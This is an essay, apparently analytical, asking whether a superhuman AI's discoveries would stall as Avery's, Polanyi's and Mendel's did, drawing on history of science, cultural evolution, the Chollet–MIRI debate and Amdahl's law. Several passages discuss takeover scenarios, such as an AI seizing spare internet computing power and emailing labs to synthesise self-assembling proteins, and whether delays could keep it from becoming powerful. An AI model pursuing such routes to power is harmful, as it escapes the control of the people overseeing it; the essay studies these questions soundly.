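# Would a superhuman AI's discoveries stall as premature human discoveries did?

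## What makes a correct discovery stall?

A premature discovery is a correct discovery that others cannot yet connect to accepted knowledge or put to use. Its discoverer publishes it, often with good evidence, and very little follows for years. Historians and scientists have studied such cases mostly to learn about research communities. The discoveries of a superhuman AI, one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might stall in the same way.

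The usual account of premature discovery comes from *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, a 1972 paper by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Five years earlier, Stent had published a historical essay on molecular genetics that never mentioned Oswald Avery, the bacteriologist whose group at the Rockefeller Institute identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944. When a microbiologist wrote in to complain, Stent agreed that he should have named Avery but did not accept that molecular genetics had grown out of Avery's proof. For years geneticists had hardly used the proof, which Stent called premature.

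Stent calls a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, which is what a scientific community generally accepts at a given time. He left reception out of the definition because if "premature" just meant that nobody took the discovery up, it could not explain why nobody did. A result that people missed because it appeared in an obscure journal, or because its author hated publicity, does not qualify. Since the test needs no hindsight, Stent could apply it to claims from his own day.

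### DNA, 1944 to 1952

In 1928 the English pathologist Fred Griffith injected mice with two types of pneumococci, the bacteria that cause pneumonia. One type was alive but had lost its virulence, and the other was virulent but had been killed by heat. Neither should have hurt the mice, but they died, and Griffith recovered from them living bacteria of the type he had injected dead (Gordon Bearn, *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty*, 1985). Something in the dead cells had changed the live ones, and their descendants kept the change.

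Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty identified the substance that transformed bacteria as DNA. Jacob Stegenga's *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (2011) sets out the several kinds of evidence in their 1944 paper. The proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus in the purified material were close to the theoretical values for DNA. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA did not affect the material's activity, but enzyme preparations that digest DNA destroyed it. Three thousandths of a microgram could transform bacteria, so an impurity seemed an unlikely cause.

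Avery's result was hard to accept because of what scientists believed about DNA. Under the tetranucleotide hypothesis, proposed by his Rockefeller colleague Phoebus Levene, DNA consisted of four chemical units in equal amounts. Chemists first thought the whole molecule was a single set of the four. When they realized it was far larger, they mostly supposed that the same four units repeated in the same order (ABCDABCD). Such a molecule would be the same in every species and could not carry genetic information. Proteins vary enormously, so biologists thought genes were made of protein. Avery and his coauthors recognized this difficulty and wrote that if their result held up, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis nobody had yet determined.

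Many biologists also doubted that bacteria had genes at all. The chemical tests of the time could miss as much as 5 percent protein, and Alfred Mirsky, another Rockefeller colleague, argued for years that a trace of protein might be the active substance. A pure enzyme that attacked only DNA would have helped, but the group had none in 1944. At a reunion of the participants, reported in Susan Blum's *Scientists discuss historic research* (1994), McCarty recalled that they had to purify one themselves. While writing up that work, he came across a 1941 German paper on the same enzyme and got a copy through the US office that held enemy property.

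Researchers knew about Avery's discovery, but what they wrote about it was vague. Stegenga counts more than 300 citations of the 1944 paper between 1945 and 1954. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1972), in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*, remembered Avery's name as a household word, too familiar to need a reference. Max Delbrück, who led a circle of researchers working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), read about the result in a private letter months before it appeared in print. Yet at a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave the discovery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the active material was pure DNA. Hermann Muller, the leading theorist of the gene, wrote his essay on the nature of the gene without mentioning Avery or DNA. The Nobel committee considered Avery and put off a decision.

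Alfred Hershey, a member of the phage circle, gave a blunt explanation at the 1994 reunion of why the discovery that genes are made of DNA stalled. For someone thinking about inheritance, he said, "who gives a damn what the substance is?" Geneticists in the 1940s crossed organisms and counted offspring, and the discovery did not change how they did this.

The 1944 paper did lead Erwin Chargaff, a chemist at Columbia University, to turn his laboratory almost entirely to nucleic acids. He reasoned that if genes were DNA, then DNA should differ between species, so he developed methods to measure its four units precisely. By 1950 he had shown that the units do not occur in equal amounts and that their proportions vary from species to species. This disproved the tetranucleotide hypothesis and made it conceivable that DNA could carry a message in the order of its units.

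Two years later Hershey and Martha Chase labeled the DNA of a bacteriophage with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulfur, let the virus infect bacteria, and tracked the labels. At least 80 percent of the DNA entered the cells, while at least 80 percent of the protein stayed outside. According to Stent, the effect was immediate and dramatic. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code, and James Watson and Francis Crick had set out to find the structure of DNA, which they published in 1953.

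*A Speculative History of DNA* (Cobb, 2016) points out that there was no single moment when biologists accepted that genes are made of DNA. As late as 1961, an article in *Nature* still allowed that they might be protein. René Dubos, who worked next door to Avery for fourteen years, thought that most of the field had accepted Avery's conclusion before Hershey and Chase reported their results (*The Professor, the Institute, and DNA*, 1976). Their experiment was also weaker than Avery's because it left more room for protein contamination, and Cobb argues that data of that quality would have convinced nobody had Avery's not come first.

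The weaker evidence was therefore more readily accepted. Stent's account explains this fairly well, because by 1952 Chargaff had removed the main reason for thinking that DNA could not carry genetic information. Bearn is drawn to a less flattering explanation, that phage researchers trusted phage data and cared little about research on pneumococci. Both explanations could be true. Either way, the delay was real, though it ended less suddenly than Stent remembered.

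Bearn's more serious complaint is that Stent misdescribes the obstacle. He suspects that every surprising result would count as premature under Stent's criterion. And some geneticists did make the connection that Stent says they could not make. Sewall Wright wrote in 1945 that the results suggested the isolation and transfer of a gene, and the French biologist André Boivin declared in 1947 that genes were DNA. (Bearn also lists Muller, but he is a poor example, since he was ready to see a gene in Avery's extract partly because Mirsky had persuaded him that it still contained protein.) Bearn thinks the real difficulty was practical, in that even those who believed the result did not know what to do next. Lederberg called the paper "terrific and unlimited in its implications" and tried at once to transform a bread mold with DNA. When that failed, he looked for mating in bacteria instead and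 found it.

Bearn is right that Stent's criterion is too narrow, since it covers only how a discovery connects to other ideas. A poor connection is enough to stall a discovery, but one that connects well enough can also stall if it gives people nothing to do.

### Polanyi's defense of neglect

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who later turned to philosophy, had a worse time than Avery, whose critics at least argued with him. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the force pulling a molecule toward the surface depends only on the molecule's position, not on whether other gas molecules are already there. He had strong experimental evidence, but physicists had just discovered how important electrical forces are in holding matter together, and they assumed that adsorption must be electrical too.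 Electrical attraction was incompatible with Polanyi's assumption. Leading authorities found the theory ridiculous, and Polanyi believed that he would have lost his career if he had kept defending it without also publishing more acceptable work.

In the 1930s physicists developed a new account of cohesive forces, based on quantum mechanics, that allowed the molecules to behave just as Polanyi's experiments indicated. This removed the objection to his theory, but because of the theory's reputation, chemists did not rediscover it until the 1950s. Stent's criterion does not explain this delay of some twenty years.

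Looking back after half a century, Polanyi defended the people who had rejected him. He argued that scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to work together at all. They must therefore presume that any evidence against that view is wrong, and set it aside even when they cannot explain it, hoping it will turn out to be false or irrelevant. In a passage from 1963 that Nathan Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi calls the authority of scientific opinion indispensable but its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress."

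Stent took the same side, arguing that a community that followed up every such claim would be overwhelmed by false leads, according to the publisher's summary of Ernest Hook's collection *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*. His example was memory transfer. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they could train an animal, make an extract from its tissues, and transfer the memory to an untrained animal by injecting or feeding it the extract. If true, this was a very important discovery, but hardly any neurophysiologists tried to check it. Nothing they knew about the brain explained how it could store a learned task in a molecule, and those who did try the experiments had trouble repeating them.

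The neurophysiologists who ignored memory transfer and the chemists who ignored Polanyi followed the same rule. Memory transfer turned out to be wrong and Polanyi right, but neither group could have known that at the time.

A discovery can also stall because, without some hypothesis about how a supposed effect works, scientists cannot tell whether an observation supports it or one of the countless alternatives. Stent takes this argument from his Berkeley colleague C. West Churchman, who was writing about extrasensory perception. It fits Avery's case closely. As long as nobody could imagine how DNA might carry specificity, a skeptic could always attribute his result to a trace of protein, and further purification only made the trace smaller. Stegenga concludes that the skeptics of the 1940s were justified, given what they knew.

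However, the defense holds only if most claims with no link to canonical knowledge are false and checking them takes a lot of work. The presumption against such claims is much harder to justify when their source is usually right or when they are easy to check.

### Absorptive capacity

A community could in principle relax the policy Polanyi describes, but no change of policy would remove the limit that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal describe in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it commercially, and they argue that this ability depends largely on how much related knowledge the firm already has.

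They base their case on the psychology of learning. People store new ideas by linking them to old ones, so they remember more about a subject when they already know related things. In one study they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. So learning is slowest in really new domains, where people have the fewest old ideas to link to.

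A discovery can also stall within an organization. The organization may rely on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. But if the colleagues lack the background to understand the translation, hiring a more brilliant gatekeeper will not help. Nor can a firm simply buy that background when it needs it, because much of it comes as a by-product of doing research or manufacturing. A firm that skips a field early may therefore be shut out of it later.

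Absorptive capacity is a concept about firms, and nobody has measured it for genetics in 1944. Still, it accounts for something that Stent's criterion leaves out: why one reader could build a research program on a paper that another reader did nothing with. Chargaff, who built on Avery's paper, was a chemist. The phage group had the intelligence to do the same, and they had the information too, since Salvador Luria, Delbrück's close collaborator, had visited Avery and heard the whole story from him in person. But Luria later admitted that the group had been "blocked in biochemical thinking."

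### Four missing complements

Avery and Polanyi lacked complements, the things a discovery needs before it has effects. A missing complement sets an absorption limit, which is a limit on how fast anyone can understand, test, build or use the discovery. Four kinds of complement matter most, and a discovery may lack several at once.

A correct discovery may stall because it lacks further evidence, as Avery's result did until Chargaff measured the composition of DNA. It may lack a tool or a component. George Cayley had sketched the fixed-wing aircraft by 1799, about a century before anyone had an engine light and powerful enough to fly one with a pilot aboard. It may lack production capacity. The general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s needed thousands of precise metal parts, which the workshops of the day made slowly and at great expense. Or it may lack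 an audience. In 1865 Gregor Mendel explained heredity in peas with statistics that were unfamiliar to biologists, and they did not return to his work for 35 years.

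## Why might a superhuman AI's discoveries stall in the same way?

Avery, Polanyi and Mendel each knew something that the people around them could not yet use. A superhuman AI might be in that position much of the time. The argument that its discoveries would stall has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A discovery has effects only once its complements exist.
2. The further ahead of its time a discovery is, the more of its complements are missing.
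3. A superhuman AI's discoveries would be far ahead of their time.
4. The AI could not supply the missing complements much faster than society does.
5. So its discoveries would stall.

The conclusion has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, the AI's discoveries would have little effect for decades, as Mendel's had little effect for 35 years. In the weak version, they would take some time to have effects, perhaps weeks or years. The weak version is hard to deny, since cells take time to grow and factories take time to build however intelligent the AI is, but it is also much less reassuring. Anyone who expects absorption limits to keep a superhuman AI from becoming powerful needs the strong version to be true, or at least a delay long enough for other people to use.

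Premise 1 follows from the definition of a complement. The other three are claims about the world, and they could be false.

### Inherited knowledge

Much of the support for the argument comes from research on cumulative culture, the process by which each generation inherits techniques and adds a little to them. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks people owe their success much more to this process than to individual brainpower. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he gave the example of bitter cassava, a root crop that contains cyanide. Rinsing improves the taste but leaves enough poison to cause illness over the years. South American peoples developed a long procedure that removes it. Nobody had to understand why it worked, because families who processed their cassava more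 thoroughly did better and their neighbors copied them. When the plant reached Africa, people began eating it without the full procedure and fell ill.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) extend the point to modern invention. They argue that new inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, so a society's rate of innovation depends on how many minds it connects and how different those minds are. Henrich applies this even to Einstein, who before 1905 belonged to a reading group of about five friends that worked through the books containing the main ideas behind special relativity. Einstein also examined devices for synchronizing clocks across Europe in his job at the patent office. Henri Poincaré reached the same equation at about the same time but saw less significance in it.

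*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) also reports an experiment in which people built virtual artifacts on a computer. Reasoning ability mattered a good deal, but groups produced more complex artifacts than any isolated individual could in the same amount of time. The time limit matters here because an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person effectively has more time. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. A superhuman AI would start with a great deal of intelligence but only as much techne as the world's existing tools allow.

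*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that builds on Henrich's work, argues that AI in particular would stall. It starts from the scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. The essay treats size as a measure of how much a model thinks and data as a measure of how much it has observed. Adding more of one without the other gives diminishing returns, so a mind that runs out of new observations soon stops making progress, however much it thinks. New observations come from trial and error. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had the budget to fail with rockets until they knew enough to succeed. A few centuries ago physicists could gather the data for a new theory in their back yards, but now they need machines that cost billions. An AI attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would have to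 fail first, and people would notice the failures.

This is a good argument against what the writer Kevin Kelly calls "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve such problems. But *Limits to Learning* mostly gives reasons to doubt that an AI could get far ahead of humanity, whereas the argument about premature discoveries is that an AI that did get far ahead would then be stuck.

One of the essay's thought experiments supports the claim that an AI could not think its way fifty years ahead, but undermines the claim that the AI would stall if it did. The choice is between immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years and an IQ of 200. The reader is supposed to prefer the papers, and probably should. But a biologist of 1944 who received all the papers up to 1994 would have more than thousands of discoveries far ahead of their time. She would also learn from the papers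 which enzymes to purify, how to build the instruments, and which experiments had won over the doubters. If knowledge from the future is as valuable as the essay supposes, that is because it includes instructions for producing much of what a discovery needs to be accepted and used.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, suggests a way to measure how much can be discovered by reasoning from old data. He asks how fast an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 could arrive at general relativity. A quick success would count heavily against *Limits to Learning*, since nearly all the evidence that guided Einstein came after 1700.

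Cumulative culture is also a much stronger objection to a single mind than to a population of them. *Limits to Learning* says that no individual intelligence could threaten humanity's existence but concedes that a group of AIs could, because copies are easy to make and could build up a culture of their own. Henrich agreed with Patel that his own work makes a single all-powerful superintelligence less likely, but he also thinks AI has great potential to expand the network of minds that produces inventions.

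Henrich does worry that copies of an AI may be too much alike. Many innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and a uniform population has fewer of both. People who are too closely connected can also all settle on the same mediocre solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 and then largely disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range. A million copies of one AI might similarly all commit to one approach and neglect the alternatives. But Henrich also pointed out the obvious remedy, which is to run many different versions.

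### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, and so on until AIs far exceed human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

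Chollet first argues that if brains were what limited human achievement, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, and they do not. He concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence." MIRI answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Even the brightest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could.

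MIRI has the stronger argument in this exchange, although the chimpanzee comparison is weaker than it looks. Henrich would say that humans reached the Moon through accumulated culture and that most human societies never came close. But he accepts that accumulating this culture also required genetic changes, so chimpanzees with access to a library would not have reached the Moon.

The second argument is more important here because it generalizes premise 4. Chollet says that even if one part of a system can improve itself, other parts will become bottlenecks. His main evidence is that science has had steadily better tools, yet in his view physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers must train for longer and specialize more narrowly. MIRI broadly accepts this description of recent science but attributes the slowdown to human institutions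 and to every newborn having to learn everything from scratch, neither of which need apply to an AI.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, disagrees with Chollet about the historical record. He thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to do more science. For instance, physicists run simulations on computers, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers, so discoveries supply the complements that other discoveries need.

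The same disagreement continues in 2026 with better data. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, partly because each further step takes much more computing power and money. But Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. There is already some evidence of a speedup. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes a guess by the evaluator METR, which has examined Anthropic's internal data, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. This is compatible with Naam's estimate, because AI can speed up progress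 a great deal without the loop sustaining itself.

Chollet is still pursuing AI that can do science, and his new laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves through experience and accelerates scientific progress, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

### Discoveries within reach

An AI that knew of a thousand useful things, nine hundred of which required tools that nobody had, could start with the other hundred. Premise 3 wrongly treats the AI as if it had to start with its most advanced discovery.

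*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why this choice matters. It models innovation as a search for designs that people can make from a set of components. How useful a component is depends on which others the innovator already has, so one that is nearly useless early on can later overtake one that looked better. This change seems like luck to an innovator who fails to anticipate it, but one who can predict it can plan strategically, such as by acquiring components before they become valuable. A superhuman AI should be unusually good at predicting such changes. It could choose discoveries that can be exploited with existing tools, and favor those that supply what later discoveries will need.

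"Far ahead" is also ambiguous in this premise. A discovery may be far ahead because it is very hard to find, or because it depends on complements that do not exist yet. The two often occur together, but not always. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, was extremely hard to find, yet astronomers tested it at the solar eclipse of 1919 with the kinds of telescopes and photographic plates they already had. (Practical uses, such as correcting the clocks on navigation satellites, took another half century or more.) Premise 2 is plausible only if "far ahead" means lacking complements, and then it is close to a tautology. A superhuman AI's discoveries would be hard for humans to find, but they would not necessarily lack complements.

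Recent progress in mathematics supports this. In 2023, AI failed at four-digit addition. By 2026, it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel, whom Smith quotes, says current AIs do so well in mathematics because they combine great persistence with a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from adjacent fields. This is the kind of recombination Henrich describes. The results were very hard for people to find, but they drew on ideas already in print.

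Defenders of premise 3 can make a narrower claim, that the discoveries that would confer overwhelming power may be exactly the ones that need tools and factories nobody has, while those within reach are also within reach of competitors. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe multiple invention as nearly ubiquitous and list calculus, the telephone and natural selection among the examples. It happens among AI companies too. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, which is too short a lead to give much advantage.

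But this applies only to rivals of about equal ability. If one AI were far better than every other researcher, human or machine, it could make discoveries that need only existing tools but that no one else could make. Whether a superhuman AI would have peers is a separate question from whether its discoveries would stall. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form: some of the AI's discoveries would be far ahead of their complements, and it could leave those for later.

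### A far abler Avery

Suppose Avery had been as far ahead of his colleagues in 1944 as a superhuman AI would be ahead of everyone alive today. What would he still have needed to keep his discovery from stalling?

A superhuman Avery would have known what was missing without being told, since the real Avery pointed it out in his own paper. The next inference, that the genes of phages must also be DNA, did not require a superhuman mind either. Stent, who joined Delbrück's phage group in 1948, four years before Hershey and Chase showed this, later regretted not being astute enough to infer it from Avery's result.

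The abler Avery would then have had to make Chargaff's measurements. Chargaff relied on paper chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture as a solvent carries them along a sheet of filter paper. British chemists published the technique in 1944, the same year as Avery's paper, but somebody who had thought of it earlier could have made the equipment from ordinary laboratory supplies. Chargaff took about six years and spent a good part of that time developing methods. An Avery who knew from the start which measurement would matter, and how to make it, might have finished in one or two. That is a guess, but nothing in the chemistry seems to require six years.

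The Hershey–Chase experiment would have been harder to do earlier because it needed radioactive phosphorus and sulfur. Cyclotrons made these in small quantities before the war, but American laboratories could not order them from the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until 1946. However, the more capable Avery could have done without the experiment, since it mattered largely for persuading people who worked on phages. With Chargaff's measurements, he might have gone straight to working out the structure of DNA. Crude X-ray photographs of DNA had existed since 1938.

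So a far abler Avery could probably have cut the eight-year stall to two or three years, working mostly with what was already available. This counts against the strong conclusion, because a better scientist could have gathered the missing evidence that held up Avery's discovery.

The comparison changes if we measure practical power instead of acceptance by biologists. The first drug made by genetic engineering, human insulin from bacteria, reached patients in the 1980s, almost forty years after Avery's paper. Researchers first had to work out the genetic code, find enzymes that cut DNA at chosen places, and learn to insert genes into bacteria and grow the bacteria in bulk. A superior mind would have taken fewer wrong turns, but every step also required a great deal of laboratory work, more than Avery could have done alone. He was 66 when the paper came out and died eleven years later, and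 Mendel died sixteen years before other botanists returned to his work.

An AI would be free of some of these limits. Many copies could work at once, one doing Chargaff's work and another Hershey's, and each could pass on what it learned to the rest without years of teaching. Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeeper problem would not arise, because every copy would have the same background. The copies would also be an audience for one another. But copying the AI would not provide more laboratories, so a million copies sharing one bench would have to wait to run the excellent experiments they thought of.

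The world has also acquired many complements since 1944. A laboratory can now read the order of the units in a bacterium's DNA within a day or so, and companies will make a stretch of DNA to order, so Avery's problem would now be solved within a week. These advances only partly support the conclusion that an AI today would have it much easier than he did, because an AI fifty years ahead of the present would need tools that don't exist yet, just as he did in 1944. The better reason to think stalls would be shorter now is that so many modern tools are general. Computers and DNA synthesis can serve discoveries that nobody had in mind when they were developed, whereas a cyclotron was of little help to most of the scientists of 1944.

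### Hindsight

Historians remember premature discoveries because they were neglected and later proved right, and both conditions distort the sample. In 1948 Stent listened to an argument between Luria and a physicist named Roberts, who thought that molecular beam experiments might give a fair test of extrasensory perception. Luria said that it was unscientific even to discuss such rubbish. Stent thought at the time that both were right, and for years he could not resolve the disagreement. Roberts would probably appear in books alongside Avery and Mendel if extrasensory perception had proved real, but it did not, and hardly anyone remembers him as ahead of his time.

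Lists of premature discoveries leave out discoveries that were hard to make but that people used at once. The known cases therefore show that a correct discovery can stall for decades, but not how often advanced discoveries stall, which we would need to know to predict an AI's future from them. The record is also biased in the opposite direction. It omits the longest stalls, because discoveries that nobody ever recovered have left no trace. We cannot measure either bias, and it would be unwise to assume that they cancel out.

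### How long would the AI have to wait?

The two sides disagree mostly about premise 4, particularly the words "much faster". Chollet and *Limits to Learning* both establish that an AI would need experience of the world. MIRI accepts this but replies that it doesn't show the amount needed is large enough to slow the AI down. Chollet had doubted that a human brain could learn to operate an octopus's body, and MIRI asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to do so. Similarly, even if each advance depends on the previous one, a more powerful mind could still go through the sequence much faster.

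MIRI's favorite example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything humans had learned about the board game Go in three days of playing against itself. *Limits to Learning* answers that the rules of Go are known exactly, so self-play gave the program practically unlimited data, and that there is no such simulator for the world at large. This is a good argument about medicine and engineering, but it is much weaker for mathematics and some kinds of programming, where a computer can check the results, as in Go.

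The disagreement can be expressed as a single number. Let *w* be the share of a research project's time that goes to waiting for the world (for cultures to grow, say, or parts to arrive) and let the AI do everything else *s* times as fast as people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The factor can never exceed 1/*w*, however large *s* becomes. MIRI guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, and had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments, might make progress fifty times faster. That corresponds to a *w* of about 2 percent, at which a thirty-year research program would take about seven months. The same program would take three years if waiting took up 10 percent of the time, and fifteen if it took up half.

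The strong conclusion therefore holds only if waiting makes up most of the time and the AI can't reduce it; it isn't enough that some waiting is unavoidable. The second condition is harder to meet because *w* is not fixed, as the example of cassava shows. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that the amounts of cyanide that do lasting harm are too small to taste. The people who developed the procedure could therefore test it only by seeing whether families stayed healthy over many years. A chemist who can measure cyanide directly still has to wait for the result, but only for about a day.

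## Could the AI run the experiments its discoveries depend on?

Kevin Kelly coined the term "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario popular among people who expected an intelligence explosion, in which a newly superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how to design proteins, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make them. Two days later, FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better machines. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

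He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Somebody has to run the experiments, and those can't go faster than a cell's metabolism. Physicists likewise need a collider to find out what subatomic particles do. A cure for aging would take many generations of experiments on living organisms, and then on people. Computer models wouldn't avoid the delay, because somebody has to test them against the slow processes they represent.

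Kelly's argument is a good one against an instant transformation, which is what he meant it to be. He accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but he also tells his readers they can relax, and that doesn't follow. He says experiments on organisms take "years, or months, or at least days", and an AI whose experiments took days could finish a great many in a year.

Kelly also exaggerates when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before a collider found it. They needed the collider to confirm that the particle existed, but they already had the idea and knew what to look for.

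### Learning more from less

The most direct reply to Kelly is *Think Twice* (2013), an essay apparently by the futurist Michael Anissimov. It divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and how fast it can get more.

The essay points to discoveries that came late. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew one until the eighteenth century. People were making lenses 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until 1665. The balloon is the reverse of a premature discovery, because only the idea was missing. There are probably more such ideas today, and an AI could find them without waiting for new experiments. The examples don't show how many there are, or whether any would be powerful.

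*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits. The essay infers that scientific breakthroughs might need less data than we suppose. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face and only had to recognize it. Someone who had never seen it would have learned very little from the portrait about what he looked like.

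Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes the bolder claim in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Scientists do extract much less from their data than it contains, but considering a hypothesis is different from knowing that it is true. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than a pixel, so no amount of thought about those three frames could decide between them. In the story, a civilization of fast thinkers deduces the physics of a much slower one from a few images, but it still has to get the slow beings' laboratories to make its proteins.

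In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala considers some skeptics' argument that extra intelligence soon stops helping because the world is too unpredictable. Weather forecasts, for example, are less accurate further ahead because small errors in the initial measurements grow, and more computing power cannot replace measurements that nobody took. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

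Sotala's evidence isn't strong enough to support his conclusion that an AI might become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks. He finds no firm lower bound on how long an AI would need, but an unknown lower bound could still be high. His own review of human expertise also gives some support to Kelly. Weather forecasters become skilled because they soon learn whether they were right. In fields where feedback is slow or unclear, people with years of experience are often little better than novices. An AI studying human aging would also have to wait for feedback.

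### How much waiting matters

With *p* for the share of a project's time that goes to thinking and *k* for how many times faster the AI thinks, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*).

If thinking takes half the time (*p* = 0.5) and the AI thinks a thousand times faster (*k* = 1000), the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If the AI also needs 2.3 times fewer experiments, and the waiting shrinks in proportion, the speed-up becomes 1 / (0.5/2.3 + 0.5/1000), or about 4.6. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *p* for science as a whole, and the figure of 2.3 comes from a test in machine learning, which may be a poor guide to biology. But once thinking takes almost no time, any cut in the waiting speeds up the whole project by nearly the same factor. Fast thinking alone would shorten a thirty-year research program to fifteen years. Cutting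 the waiting by a factor of 2.3 as well would shorten it to six and a half, and by a factor of ten, to about a year and a half.

Some of this waiting depends more on resources and urgency than on nature. *Think Twice* credits the six years of the Second World War with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, though radar was already in use before the war and the first jet flew a few days before it began. Engineers still developed all five much faster than they would have in peacetime. No physical process had sped up, but the engineers had more money, more colleagues and a more urgent reason to finish.

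Today's AI speeds up some stages of research much more than others. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two systems that generate and refine hypotheses, did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months, according to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. But the disease damages the eye over years, so testing whether a treatment slows it takes far longer than thinking of one.

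In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44 percent said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also records impressions, not how long any project took. Even so, the responses are what one would expect if AI had sped up the thinking but not most of the waiting.

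A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is less of a problem if the AI can tell which ones deserve a test, because it can test those first. Scientists cannot yet rely on AI to do this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question AI research agents raise for science funders.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) gives rough estimates of *p*, based on 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, present AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of the hours that researchers spend on a new study, and it could roughly double output in statistics and computer science. This is close to what the formula gives, since an AI that did 52 percent of the work instantly would make research 2.1 times faster. If AI could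 do every task, the estimated gain would be sixteenfold.

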